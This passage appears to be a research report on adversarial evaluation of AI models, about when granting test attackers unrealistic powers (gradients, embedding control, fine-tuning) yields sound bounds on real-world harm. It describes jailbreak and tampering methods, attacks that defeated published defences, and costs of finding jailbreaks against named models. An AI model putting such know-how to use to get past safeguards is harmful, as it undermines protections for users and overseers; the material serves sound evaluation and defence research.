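# When unrealistically strong attackers give useful safety bounds

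## What extra powers do evaluators give attackers, and why?

Adversarial evaluation tests an AI system by attacking it. Testers try to make the system do something its developers meant to prevent, such as explaining how to build a weapon, and record how often they succeed. Each test assumes a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a security claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Evaluators frequently give the test attacker powers, or affordances, that no user of the finished product will have, in the hope that a system that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones.

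Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, ran such a test on a version of Llama 2, Meta's freely downloadable language model, that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The testers added a few vectors (lists of numbers of the kind the model uses internally) to each question and adjusted the numbers to steer the model towards answering. This recovered significantly more of the supposedly deleted material than typed questions did. Suppose a company offers the same model through a web page with a text box. Its customers can only type, so they cannot enter the testers' vectors. The company has to decide whether the test result is a warning about its product.

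### Where an attacker can reach into a model

Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which outputs new vectors called activations. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the vectors it receives. Developers set the weights during training, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Fine-tuning is a further, usually short, round of training that changes the weights.

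A gradient measures how a small change to each number in the computation would affect a chosen outcome, such as the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to help. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. An attacker who can compute them can use them to choose which changes to the input to try, instead of having to guess, read the reply and guess again.

Someone who types a prompt can only select vectors from the model's lookup table, one per token, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. An embedding attack sets the vectors directly and can use values that match no token. Model tampering changes the model's internal activations or its weights.

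### Who has these powers in reality

Researchers usually sort attackers into two groups, black-box and white-box. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prompt-based attacks, defines black-box attackers as those who see only inputs and outputs, though they may practise on another model, and white-box attackers as those who have full access to parameters, gradients and architecture. The survey leaves out attackers who can fine-tune the model or write the beginning of its answer. This report needs more than two groups because different people have different parts of the access that "white-box" covers.

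| Affordance | Users of a closed service | Customers of a fine-tuning service | Holders of open or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access (send text, read replies) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output probabilities | Sometimes, depending on model and settings | Sometimes | Yes |
| Gradients | No, except on some other model | No, except on some other model | Yes |
| Embedding control | No | No | Yes |
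| Activation edits | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes, through the provider's interface | Yes |
| Knowledge of the defence | Partial, but prudent testers assume it | Partial, but prudent testers assume it | Partial: the weights are visible, the training data often are not |
| Unlimited attempts | No | No | Yes, as far as their hardware allows |

Some of these entries change from month to month. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a contributor reproduced the error message that users receive when they request output probabilities from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reported obtaining the probabilities from the same series by switching reasoning off. Fine-tuning is becoming rarer at OpenAI. According to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning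 availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Microsoft, however, extended fine-tuning of two older OpenAI models for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). A threat model for a closed service therefore needs a date. It also needs an assumption about theft, since a leak of the weights moves an attacker from the left of the table to the right in one step.

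Most published tests allow more attempts than a real attacker would get. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair ASR* that commercial services impose quotas and rate limits, and may warn users who send many hostile queries or suspend their accounts.

Knowledge of the defence is a special case because security engineers routinely assume attackers have it, as a precaution against leaks. Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to black-box threat models as well. They say the defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying, but should assume that the method is public.

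Evaluators also give attackers extra powers by accident. Many automated attacks search over tokens, but a hosted model accepts only text, and no text can produce some token sequences because the tokenizer would merge neighbouring pieces differently. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a software toolbox for such tests, reports that in some cases up to 15 percent of the candidates that passed earlier tools' filters could not be produced from text. Evaluators who used those tools believed they were testing an attacker limited to text, but these candidates would require an attacker who could submit tokens directly.

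### One attack, two uses

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) distinguished two reasons for attacking a model's activations and weights. One is to learn how vulnerable the model is to tampering, and the other is to learn about prompt attacks that nobody has found yet.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model. A fine-tuning attack in the laboratory therefore directly tests what a real attacker would do, and any harm it produces is harm that a downloader could produce. Evaluators who leave it out are testing against someone weaker than the people who will have the model. Che and colleagues note, for example, that Meta's reported testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

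For a closed service, evaluators use an attacker with internal access as a stand-in for real attackers because they cannot test every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> strings of twenty tokens. Random sampling is also unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, Carlini and colleagues calculate, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it. Any harm that evaluators do find by prompting gives only a lower bound on the worst-case harm, which is the greatest harm that any attack within the threat model could cause. Evaluators also want a conservative estimate, one at least as high as the harm real attackers could cause, and they hope to get it by testing an attacker with more powers than real attackers have.

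The same test result therefore supports different conclusions about open-weight and closed models. If sixteen steps of fine-tuning restore a dangerous capability, the publisher of an open-weight model has observed an attack that its users can carry out. Users of a closed service can't tamper with the model this way, so its operator needs further evidence to infer what they can do with prompts. Che and colleagues looked for that evidence by checking whether the success of tampering attacks tracked the success of prompt attacks.

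In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) concede that critics may find attacks on internal vectors unrealistic, but they value these attacks mainly as a development tool. A developer can use them to compare two training methods without claiming anything about real attackers.

### The argument from safety factors

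The best-known argument for using a stronger attacker as a stand-in comes from Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can Generalized Adversarial Testing Enable More Rigorous LLM Safety Evals?* (Casper, 2024) starts from the gap between the failures that developers find before release and the ones they miss. Casper argues that when the stakes are high, developers should test a model under threats at least as strong as those it will meet in use, and preferably stronger. If an attacker with white-box access struggles to get harmful help from the model, it is reasonable to suppose that an attacker with black-box access will struggle much more. Engineers already take this approach when they design buildings and vehicles to bear several times their intended load. In a talk, *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, Casper mentioned a factor of about five for buildings.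 He presented the idea that the approach would carry over to language models as a hypothesis that still needed testing.

Engineers do use safety margins, and the practice fits Casper's purpose very well in one respect, because a margin can protect against a danger that the designer has not thought of. Sven Ove Hansson's encyclopedia article *Safety Factors* lists five things that engineers guard against with a safety factor: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, imperfect theory of how a structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Casper is worried about the unknown mechanisms.

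The trouble starts when one asks how large the margin is. Dr. Drang (2025), in *Factors of safety*, a blog post by a structural engineer, gives the example of a one-inch wire rope that breaks at 103,400 pounds and carries 20,000. Its factor of safety is

103,400 / 20,000 = 5.17.

An engineering safety factor is the ratio of a structure's strength to its load, which works because both are measured in the same unit. Attack strength has no unit, so nobody can state how many times stronger an attacker who edits activations is than one who only types. "Three times stronger than any real attacker" and "a safety factor of five" for a chatbot therefore have no clear meaning.

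Research on image classifiers has a rough unit of attacker strength. Testers commonly cap how far an attacker may alter a picture, for instance by forbidding any change to a pixel larger than some value ε, so an attacker with twice the ε may change each pixel by twice as much. Carlini and colleagues valued the cap because it made robustness a well-defined quantity, but they admitted that it does not match real threats. Research on language models lacks even this imperfect measure. *AdversariaLLM* observes that a realistic attacker may write nearly anything, so the distance from some original text does not limit the attack.

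Several groups have proposed units of effort instead. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the arithmetic operations that an attack uses. They adapt this from the "work factor" in classical security, which is the computational effort needed to break a system. Another group, He and colleagues, counts calls to the target model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count dollars. In July 2026 tests by their organisation, FAR.AI, finding a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that worked on most requests in at least one dangerous domain cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

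These units make ratios meaningful, so an operator could sensibly claim that a model withstood ten times the spending the operator expects from criminals. But the price depends partly on the search method. The $58 figure came from random combinations of known tricks, which produced 63 such jailbreaks for Grok in 1,000 tries. When experts chose the combinations, they found 385 in 500 tries. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of calls. A study by He and colleagues tested two methods against Llama 3.1 8B, one in which a second language model refines the prompts and one that tries random variations. After five calls, the refining method had succeeded on 60.5 percent of harmful requests and the random one on 43.5 percent. After 100 calls, the random method led by 96.0 percent to 91.5. Units of effort also can't measure the value of a different kind of access. For example, a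 customer of a closed service cannot gain control of the embeddings by making more calls.

The analogy has a second problem, which a unit would not solve. Dr. Drang's rope can fail in basically one way, but a beam can bend permanently, buckle sideways, buckle locally or fail at its connections, and each failure mode needs its own safety factor. He cites the Tacoma Narrows bridge as a case where engineers missed a mode entirely because they had not understood the load. Similarly, a model that resists changes to its activations may still yield to a persuasive paragraph if the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

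Toxicology is a closer parallel than bridges. Regulators have long set acceptable daily intakes for food additives by taking a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals and dividing it by 100. Hansson explains that people now commonly read the 100 as a factor of ten for differences between animals and humans and another ten for differences among humans. Here too, the experimenter tests one thing to protect another. But toxicologists work with doses in both species and have a conventional number for converting between them, while evaluators have no agreed way to convert edits of activations to prompts.

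One way round the missing unit is to measure the damage and leave the attack unmeasured. Varshney and Alemzadeh did roughly this for machine learning in general in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), where the safety factor becomes a ratio of risks:

max<sub>θ</sub> R(h, θ) / R*(θ).

R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h under conditions θ, R*(θ) is the lowest loss attainable under the same conditions, and the maximum selects the worst conditions. The resulting number measures harm on a scale set by the definition of the loss. The attacker affects it only through the range of conditions allowed.

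Casper's comparison of white-box with black-box access also does not need numbers. An attacker with the weights can still type prompts, and so has every option that a prompt-only attacker has, plus others. This supports a safety bound only under further conditions.

### Unrealistic does not mean strong

An attack is unrealistic if it needs powers that real attackers lack, and strong if it finds a lot of harm. Discussions of these tests often conflate the two. In image classification they went together, because white-box attacks could generally break any undefended model completely. If an attacker with no limits still failed, testers knew something was wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues explain in a 2025 position paper why this check does not carry over to language models. Text changes in discrete steps, gradients are a poorer guide to such changes, and the number of possible texts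 grows exponentially with length. Automated attacks often fell well short of complete success even on undefended language models, and human testers outperformed them.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 200 harmful requests and ten steps per attempt. One attack used gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to the request. The other two needed only text: one had a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and one applied ready-made templates. The attack success rate, here the share of requests for which a judging model rated at least one reply harmful, was 36 percent with gradients, 98 percent with rewriting and 86 percent with templates. The gradient attack also used the most processor time, roughly 3 to 10 hours per run across the models tested, compared with an hour or less for the others.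 It might have succeeded more often with more than ten steps.

The choice of attack also affected how well the defence appeared to work. On a version of the same model with extra safety training, the rewriting attack's success rate fell from 98 to 75 percent and the templates' rate fell from 86 to 83, but the gradient attack's rate rose from 36 to 67. An evaluator who relied on gradients alone would have concluded that the safety training had made the model less safe. They would also have put the attack success rate on the original model at 36 percent, when a text-only attacker had already reached 98.

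## When does resisting a stronger attacker guarantee resisting a weaker one?

The gradient attack on Qwen3-4B found far less harm than the text-only attacks, even though anyone who can compute gradients can also type prompts. Explaining this requires separating the harm an attacker could cause from the harm a particular experiment finds.

Let A(real) be the set of attacks open to real attackers, and A(test) the set open to the test attacker. Let H(a) be the harm that attack a causes, for instance the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfils. The worst-case harm for each attacker is the largest value of H in that attacker's set:

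W(real) = max H(a) over all a in A(real)

W(test) = max H(a) over all a in A(test)

Now suppose that A(test) contains every attack in A(real). The most harmful real attack is then one of the test attacker's options, so the test attacker can do at least as much harm:

W(real) ≤ W(test).

The derivation holds even if the extra powers are unrealistic, and it works without a unit for measuring attack strength. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the same reasoning in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where they called the black-box threat model a strict subset of the white-box one and concluded that white-box attacks should perform better.

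### What an experiment adds

Evaluators can't try every attack in A(test). They run some of them and record the most harm that any caused, F. Since they chose from A(test),

F ≤ W(test).

OpenAI acknowledges this limit in the 2026 system card (a document on safety testing) for its GPT-5.6 models. It describes its capability evaluations as a lower bound on what the models can do, because more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out capabilities its testers didn't see. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes from the same limit that protective measures must go beyond what evaluators demonstrated, though no one can be certain how far.

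Both F and W(real) are at most W(test), but this does not settle which of the two is larger. A conservative estimate requires F ≥ W(real). Subtracting each side from W(test) reverses the inequality:

W(test) − F ≤ W(test) − W(real).

The left side is the search gap, the extra harm the test attacker could have caused if it had found its best attack. The right side is the slack, the extra harm made possible by giving the test attacker more options than real attackers have. The estimate is conservative exactly when the search gap is no larger than the slack.

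In an invented example, real attackers could get harmful help on 20 percent of requests and the test attacker on 60 percent, so the slack is 40 points. If the evaluators find 45 percent, the search gap is 15 points and their estimate is conservative. If they find 10 percent, the gap is 50 points. They will then report half the harm that real attackers could cause, and readers may find the report especially reassuring because the test attacker was so powerful.

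Suppose the evaluators also let the test attacker edit the weights. W(test) rises to 90 percent, but the search still finds only 10 percent. The slack and the search gap each grow by 30 points, so the two increases cancel and the estimate is as bad as before. Extra access helps only if the evaluators use it to find more harm.

Nobody knows W(real) or W(test) in practice, so evaluators can't calculate the gap or the slack. But they can sometimes show that the gap exceeds the slack, because any text attack that works sets a minimum for W(real). In the Qwen tests, that minimum was 98 percent, if the judging model was right, and the gradient attack found only 36 percent. Its search gap therefore exceeded its slack by at least 62 percentage points.

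Evaluators can easily fix this by counting the text attacks in the strong attacker's total, since that attacker could have used them too. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks example by example. If one attack succeeds on requests 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on requests 31 to 70, each attack scores 40 percent alone, but an attacker who can choose between them for each request scores 70 percent. F is then at least as high as the harm from any text attack the evaluators ran, and the attacks that use internal access only need to make up for text attacks that nobody has thought of.

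### How robustness researchers put it

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, worked out the same distinction for image classifiers. Their measure of worst-case harm is the adversarial risk,

L(θ) = E[ max ℓ(m<sub>θ</sub>(x′), y) ].

Here m<sub>θ</sub> is the model, x is a picture, y is its correct label and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The maximum is over all altered pictures x′ within a fixed distance of x, and E averages the result over pictures. Researchers usually can't compute the maximum, so they use the loss on the altered picture that a chosen attack finds. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true risk and the resulting estimate the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Obscurity is the search gap for an attacker who may make only small changes to a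 picture.

Uesato and colleagues also contrast this with ordinary testing, where the average error on a random sample of pictures is an unbiased estimate of the expected error and so may come out too high or too low. The substitute for adversarial risk can only err by being too low, because any attack weaker than the worst one lowers it. They therefore conclude that a test with a fixed attack is relevant only to the extent that one would expect the attack to find adversarial examples if they exist, and they suggest considering this before running the test. For example, an attack that follows gradients will probably fail against a defence that has no usable gradients, whether or not the defence works.

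Some later statements of the idea leave this step out. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) place measured white-box robustness between worst-case robustness and robustness against less informed attackers. In terms of harm, this means that the harm a white-box attack finds is at most the worst-case harm and at least the harm that weaker attackers could cause. The first part is always true, but the second holds only when the search gap is no larger than the slack. Chen and colleagues defend the second part by saying that less informed attackers should not be stronger than adaptive white-box attackers, who tailor the attack to the defence. That argument is about W, not F. They themselves warn that their attack misses many harmful inputs when a defence adds randomness.

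Carlini and colleagues similarly write that white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers. This implication depends on another of their assumptions, that evaluators should suppose an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend whatever time the best attack requires. Such an adversary has no search gap, so the implication holds. A team with two weeks and a fixed budget can't rely on the same conclusion, because its search is limited.

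The same authors give three reasons for studying adversarial robustness: real adversaries will attack the system, developers want to know its worst-case behaviour, and the results show how far machines remain from human abilities. The second reason applies even where nobody is hostile. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers may want to test against adversarial situations even if they don't believe anyone would try to cause a crash. The inequality still holds, with chance replacing the real attacker. If the test attacker may choose any situation that could arise by accident, no accident can be worse than the attacker's worst choice. The bound may be very loose, however. An adversary who makes the car crash shows that it can fail, but not how often it will.

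### Five conditions

A strong test gives a sound and useful estimate of real harm only if five conditions hold. The examples of failure in the table are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Everything a real attacker could do is open to the test attacker | The test attacker may change every pixel slightly; a real one rotates the picture |
| Adequate search | The search gap is no larger than the slack | Evaluators hold the weights but stop a gradient attack after ten steps |
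| Same measure of harm | Results for both attackers count the same thing | The test counts complete instructions; the figure for real attackers counts every reply that is not a refusal |
| Harm from the model | The attack does not supply the harm itself | The tester's input already contains the secret that the model "reveals" |
| Small slack | W(test) is close enough to W(real) to help with a decision | The test attacker may retrain the model without limit, so every model scores 100 percent |

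The estimate can be too low if coverage or the search fails. Harm supplied by the attack and a large slack raise the estimate, and a mismatch of measures can raise or lower it.

People can easily overlook what a stronger attacker can't do, because an attacker can be much stronger in one respect and weaker in another. White-box access includes black-box access only when the two attackers face the same limits on everything else. Resisting someone who has a chatbot's weights but sends it only single messages doesn't guarantee resisting a customer who talks to it for an hour, or who uses a version that can search the web. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing any defence that claims to improve robustness in general against rotated and shifted pictures as well as small pixel changes. Access to the weights also doesn't tell evaluators which routes malicious actors could exploit, yet *What AI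 evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* requires them to be able to identify every such route before inferring that misuse risk is low.

The condition on measures looks like bookkeeping, but researchers often break it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions from comparing attack success rates rest on comparisons of apples with oranges. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that success rates differ depending on whether the judge counts every reply that is not a refusal or only useful harmful help. It also asks researchers to state whether they count single replies or requests with at least one successful reply. The second choice can matter a great deal. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5 percent of tries and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in twenty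 tries is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64 percent.

An evaluator who reports the 5 percent for a white-box attack and compares it with someone else's 64 percent for a prompt attack will think the weaker attacker is far more dangerous, even though the two attacks may be equally good.

Judges also make mistakes. The inequality F ≤ W(test) holds for harm that actually occurred, but the reported figure can exceed W(test) if the judge flags harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) explains that evaluators usually count an attack as successful when the judge flags any of its samples, so an attack that produces many samples has many chances to be counted as successful by mistake. In one comparison, best-of-N, which takes many samples, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. A figure inflated in this way may exceed W(real), but it would be conservative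 only by chance.

In image classification, an attack can clearly supply the harm itself. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack with no limit on its changes should always reach 100 percent success, if only by turning the picture into a member of another class. If someone repaints a photograph of a cat until it shows a dog, the classifier is right to label it "dog". With language models it is harder to separate what the attack adds from what the model already knew, especially when an attack seems to recover facts that developers had removed. Che and colleagues tried to separate the two by requiring each attack to work on any prompt. An input tuned to one question may force the right answer to that question, but an input that has to work on all of them has much less room to carry the answers, so its success is better evidence that the model had the knowledge.

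Assuming a stronger attacker covers more of the real ones, but it can also widen the gap between the bound and the true figure. Carlini and colleagues restrict attackers partly because an unrestricted one could alter the network's weights directly, and no defence against altered inputs would survive that. A bound of 100 percent is correct for every model, so evaluators can't use it to tell models apart. How loose a bound they can tolerate depends on what they want to decide. In the invented example above, the 45 percent finding was conservative, but an operator who would accept anything below 30 percent can't tell from it that the real figure, 20 percent, is acceptable.

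### Why a failed attack tells more than a successful one

Rearranging the definitions gives W(test) as the harm found plus the search gap. With coverage, then,

W(real) ≤ F + search gap.

If a strong attacker finds harm on 2 percent of requests, and there is good reason to believe that its search missed no more than another 5 percentage points, real attackers can't exceed 7 percent. If it finds harm on 60 percent, the rate for real attackers could be anywhere from zero up to the highest rate the strong attacker could reach, which is at least 60 percent.

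*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) contains an exact version of this asymmetry for text classifiers and an attacker who may replace words independently of one another. Film reviews in one standard collection have a median of 10<sup>31</sup> possible variants, too many to check. The method therefore constructs a larger set of outcomes that is easier to analyse and includes every outcome the permitted substitutions could produce. If the larger set contains no error, the classifier is right on every variant. If it contains an error, the classifier may still be right on all of them, because the permitted substitutions may be unable to produce that error.

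A failed attack counts as evidence only in proportion to how likely the attack was to succeed against a vulnerable model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that evaluators think there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a serious weakness open to the strong attacker. If their search would find such a weakness 95 times in 100, then a failure lowers the probability to

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 5 percent.

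If the search would find a serious weakness only 20 times in 100, the same calculation gives 44 percent, and the evaluators have learned almost nothing. If coverage holds, these figures are also upper bounds on the probability that real attackers have a serious weakness to exploit.

A successful test attack shows that a real attacker could also succeed when both have the same options, as with fine-tuning an open-weight model. Athalye and colleagues had this situation in mind when they wrote that one working attack shows a defence can be bypassed, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They kept their attacks within each defence's stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues make this a rule, writing that an attack outside the threat model may be important research but does not break the defence, because its designers never claimed it would stop such attacks.

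A strong attacker's success against a defence doesn't show whether a weaker attacker would also succeed. Chen and colleagues tested defences with a white-box attack on 50 harmful prompts, and it reduced the refusal rate of most of the non-random ones to almost zero. They say this doesn't make the defences useless in practice, since real attackers usually know less. That is a fair reading, but the results are equally compatible with an ordinary user being able to break every one of these defences. Someone would have to test weaker attackers to find out.

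### What a proof changes

The search gap exists because evaluators look for the worst attack by trying attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, contrast this with proving a limit. They speak of lower and upper bounds on robustness. For harm the two swap places: a successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst case, and a proof gives an upper bound. If U is a proven upper bound on the harm that any attack in A(test) can cause, then with coverage

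W(real) ≤ W(test) ≤ U.

F does not appear in this chain, so the result does not depend on how well anyone searched. A loose proof can put U far above W(test), but this makes the estimate too cautious rather than too optimistic, as a poor search would.

One can rule out attacks without trying them. In a toy example, a classifier scores each word in a review and adds up the scores. A ten-word review's total is 1.0 above the boundary between "negative" and "positive", and no permitted substitution lowers a word's score by more than 0.08. Ten substitutions can then lower the total by at most 0.8, so no combination changes the classification. If each word has eight options, this rules out all 8<sup>10</sup> (about 1.07 billion) combinations.

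Proofs about neural networks are hard because the networks don't simply add up scores. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gave a bound for networks with one hidden layer, valid against every attack that keeps each change to the input within a fixed limit. Carlini and Wagner judged the approach sound but much harder than attacking, and noted that all attempts so far had needed approximations. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues still found that verifying even networks of modest size was often impractical.

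A proof also gives no guarantee against attacks outside the set it covers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on a language model's vulnerability to attacks that stay within a fixed neighbourhood of an ordinary input. The bound does not apply to jailbreaks or to prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, because both fall outside that neighbourhood. A proof of this kind may cover an attacker who replaces three words of a request but not one who writes a new opening paragraph.

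Carlini and colleagues also note that proofs about classifiers generally cover only a specific list of examples, showing that no small change to any of them causes an error. The proofs give no guarantee for other pictures, which are most of what a deployed classifier will receive. Carlini and colleagues therefore do not regard these systems as provably correct in the sense that cryptographic algorithms are.

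## Why can a better-equipped attacker still find too little?

Evaluators can have complete access to a model and still miss its worst behaviour. Researchers discovered how large this search gap can be when they tested image classifiers' defences against adversarial examples. These are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. White-box attackers usually made them by following the gradient. They changed each pixel slightly in the direction that raised the error, computed the gradient again and repeated. When this failed, researchers tended to conclude that the defence worked.

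Athalye and colleagues checked that conclusion for nine methods from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Each method's designers had argued, without a proof, that it withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, which left the attacker with no useful gradient to follow. The team adapted its attacks to each method while keeping to the original paper's threat model, and broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

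### How a defence spoils the gradient

One of the seven methods, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change of colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction. The designers had written a special attack for this encoding, which made the classifier wrong on 50 percent of pictures. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier with the encoding in place but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function. Under the same limit on pixel changes, their attack made the classifier wrong on every picture.

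Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice is a poor guide to the next. The designers' strongest attack fooled the classifier on about 67 percent of the pictures it had originally got right, and they dismissed an attack on a wider range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye's team averaged the gradient over many random choices and fooled the classifier on all of those pictures. A third kind of defence passes the picture through a long computation meant to remove the attacker's changes, and gradients computed back through so many steps become too small or too large to use. The team approximated the gradient instead and raised the error rate of one such defence, PixelDefend, from the reported 54 percent to 91 percent.

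These errors also made a weaker defence look better than a stronger one. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples until it gets them right, was one of the two methods that did not obscure gradients, and the team could not raise its error rate beyond what its designers had reported. Its error rate under attack was 53 percent. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported error rate of only 20 percent, but the adapted attack raised it to 70.

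In the designers' own tests, adversarial pictures made for a different classifier, without any access to the defended one, produced an error rate of 33 percent. A white-box attacker could have used the same pictures, so the white-box error rate of 20 percent must have understated what such an attacker could do.

### When gradients make an attack worse

Gradients are a poor guide to changes in text even when nobody has deliberately made them less useful. Chen and colleagues measured how much this and other details of a search matter. Their attack adds 20 tokens to a harmful request, tries replacements for them and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying. They tested each version on 50 requests with three random seeds (starting points for the random choices in the search), against Llama 3 8B behind a filter that rejects improbable-looking text.

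| Version of the attack | Success in each run (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version, 100 steps | 90, 88, 86 | 88.0 |
| Ignores the filter while searching | 2, 0, 22 | 8.0 |
| Does not check that the model will receive the same tokens | 16, 4, 8 | 9.3 |
| Starts afresh for each request | 46, 32, 30 | 36.0 |
| Uses gradients to choose replacements | 42, 82, 4 | 42.7 |
| Full version, up to 500 steps | 98, 100, 100 | 99.3 |

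The attacker had full access to the model and the filter in every row. In the version that averaged 8.0 percent, the search optimised its tokens against the bare model, and most of the resulting prompts failed on the complete system. The 9.3 percent result was due to the tokenizer, because even an extra space can give the model different tokens from the ones the search optimised.

The reference version doesn't use gradients. Adding them halved the success rate and made each step require more computation. One experiment on one model and one filter can't show that gradients always hurt, and the three runs differed so much that a team that ran the gradient version only once might have reported 82 percent or 4 percent.

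"Success" in this experiment means that the reply contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, so the true rate of harmful help may be lower in every row of the table. This matters less for comparing the rows, since the same test was used for all of them.

In a wider test on three models, the full attack succeeded on 98 to 100 percent of requests against the four non-random defences. Chen's team also tried the same method without including the defence in the search. They optimised the added tokens on the undefended models, then used them against the defended ones, and succeeded on only 0 to 30 percent of requests.

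Three randomised defences did much better against the full attack. They randomly mask or replace some of a prompt's tokens or characters, so the model receives a different version each time. The models still refused 62 to 88 percent of requests, an attack success rate of 12 to 38 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the defences obstructing the attack's search, and think the true rate for harm is probably much higher. They argue that an attacker must be able to change a safety detector's classification, because 20 added tokens are enough to make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. But a detector that passes such a request has let nothing harmful through, so this is weak evidence about harm.

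Their other results support them better. A simple text attack, which shows the model five examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, succeeded on 84 percent of requests against one of the randomised defences on Vicuna, an older open model. The white-box attack succeeded on 18 percent against the same defence. Some of the difference comes from coverage, because the white-box attacker could add only 20 tokens, too few for five examples. Some may come from the judge, which would count a garbled answer to a scrambled prompt as a success. Even so, 18 percent is not a conservative estimate of how often attacks can beat that defence.

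### What the certificates guarantee

Because the search was unreliable, Chen and colleagues also derived guarantees that don't depend on one. These guarantees apply to a safety detector that scores many randomly altered copies of a request, each from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The system flags the request if the average score is above a threshold.

The proof is simplest for a detector that masks each token with probability β. Suppose the average score for the original request is p, and an attacker then replaces d of its tokens. With probability β<sup>d</sup>, the masking hides all d replacements, and the altered copy looks just like a masked copy of the original request. In the worst case, the detector gives a score of zero to every other copy, and all of its mistakes on the original request happen to fall among the copies where the replacements are hidden. The average score is then still at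 least

β<sup>d</sup> − (1 − p).

With β = 0.1 and a perfect score of p = 1, the guaranteed average is 0.01 after two replacements, 0.0001 after four and 0.00001 after five. The team set the threshold at 0.000046, so the guarantee covers four replacements but not five.

The certified radius is the number of token replacements that a guarantee covers. For a detector based on GPT-4o, using noise that swaps tokens for random others, the radius averaged 2.02 tokens over 50 harmful requests. An attacker can replace about two tokens anywhere in a typical request and the system will still flag it. The 6.41-token radius is for a detector based on Llama 3 8B. In that test, the team padded the request and applied the noise to everything after the first ten tokens, and the radius counts replacements in that region. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds any six tokens or rewrites the request.

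Both certificates cover only the detector's verdict, not what the language model would write. They also depend on a very sensitive detector, which flags a request if roughly one altered copy in 22,000 looks harmful (a threshold of 0.000046). The team chose this threshold by checking harmless prompts, but did not independently measure how often it would cause false alarms. When they recalculated six representative cases with a threshold of 0.1, the average radius fell to zero. The scores are estimated from a million altered copies per request, so each guarantee holds with 99 percent confidence.

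A much larger radius for replacements anywhere in a short request may not be possible. By the team's count, one can replace an average of 2.12 tokens in these requests before the harmful meaning can be removed altogether. The white-box attacker controlled 20 tokens. For attacks of that size on the randomised defences, the certificates give no upper bound on harm, and the search gives only a doubtful lower bound.

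### Stopping too early

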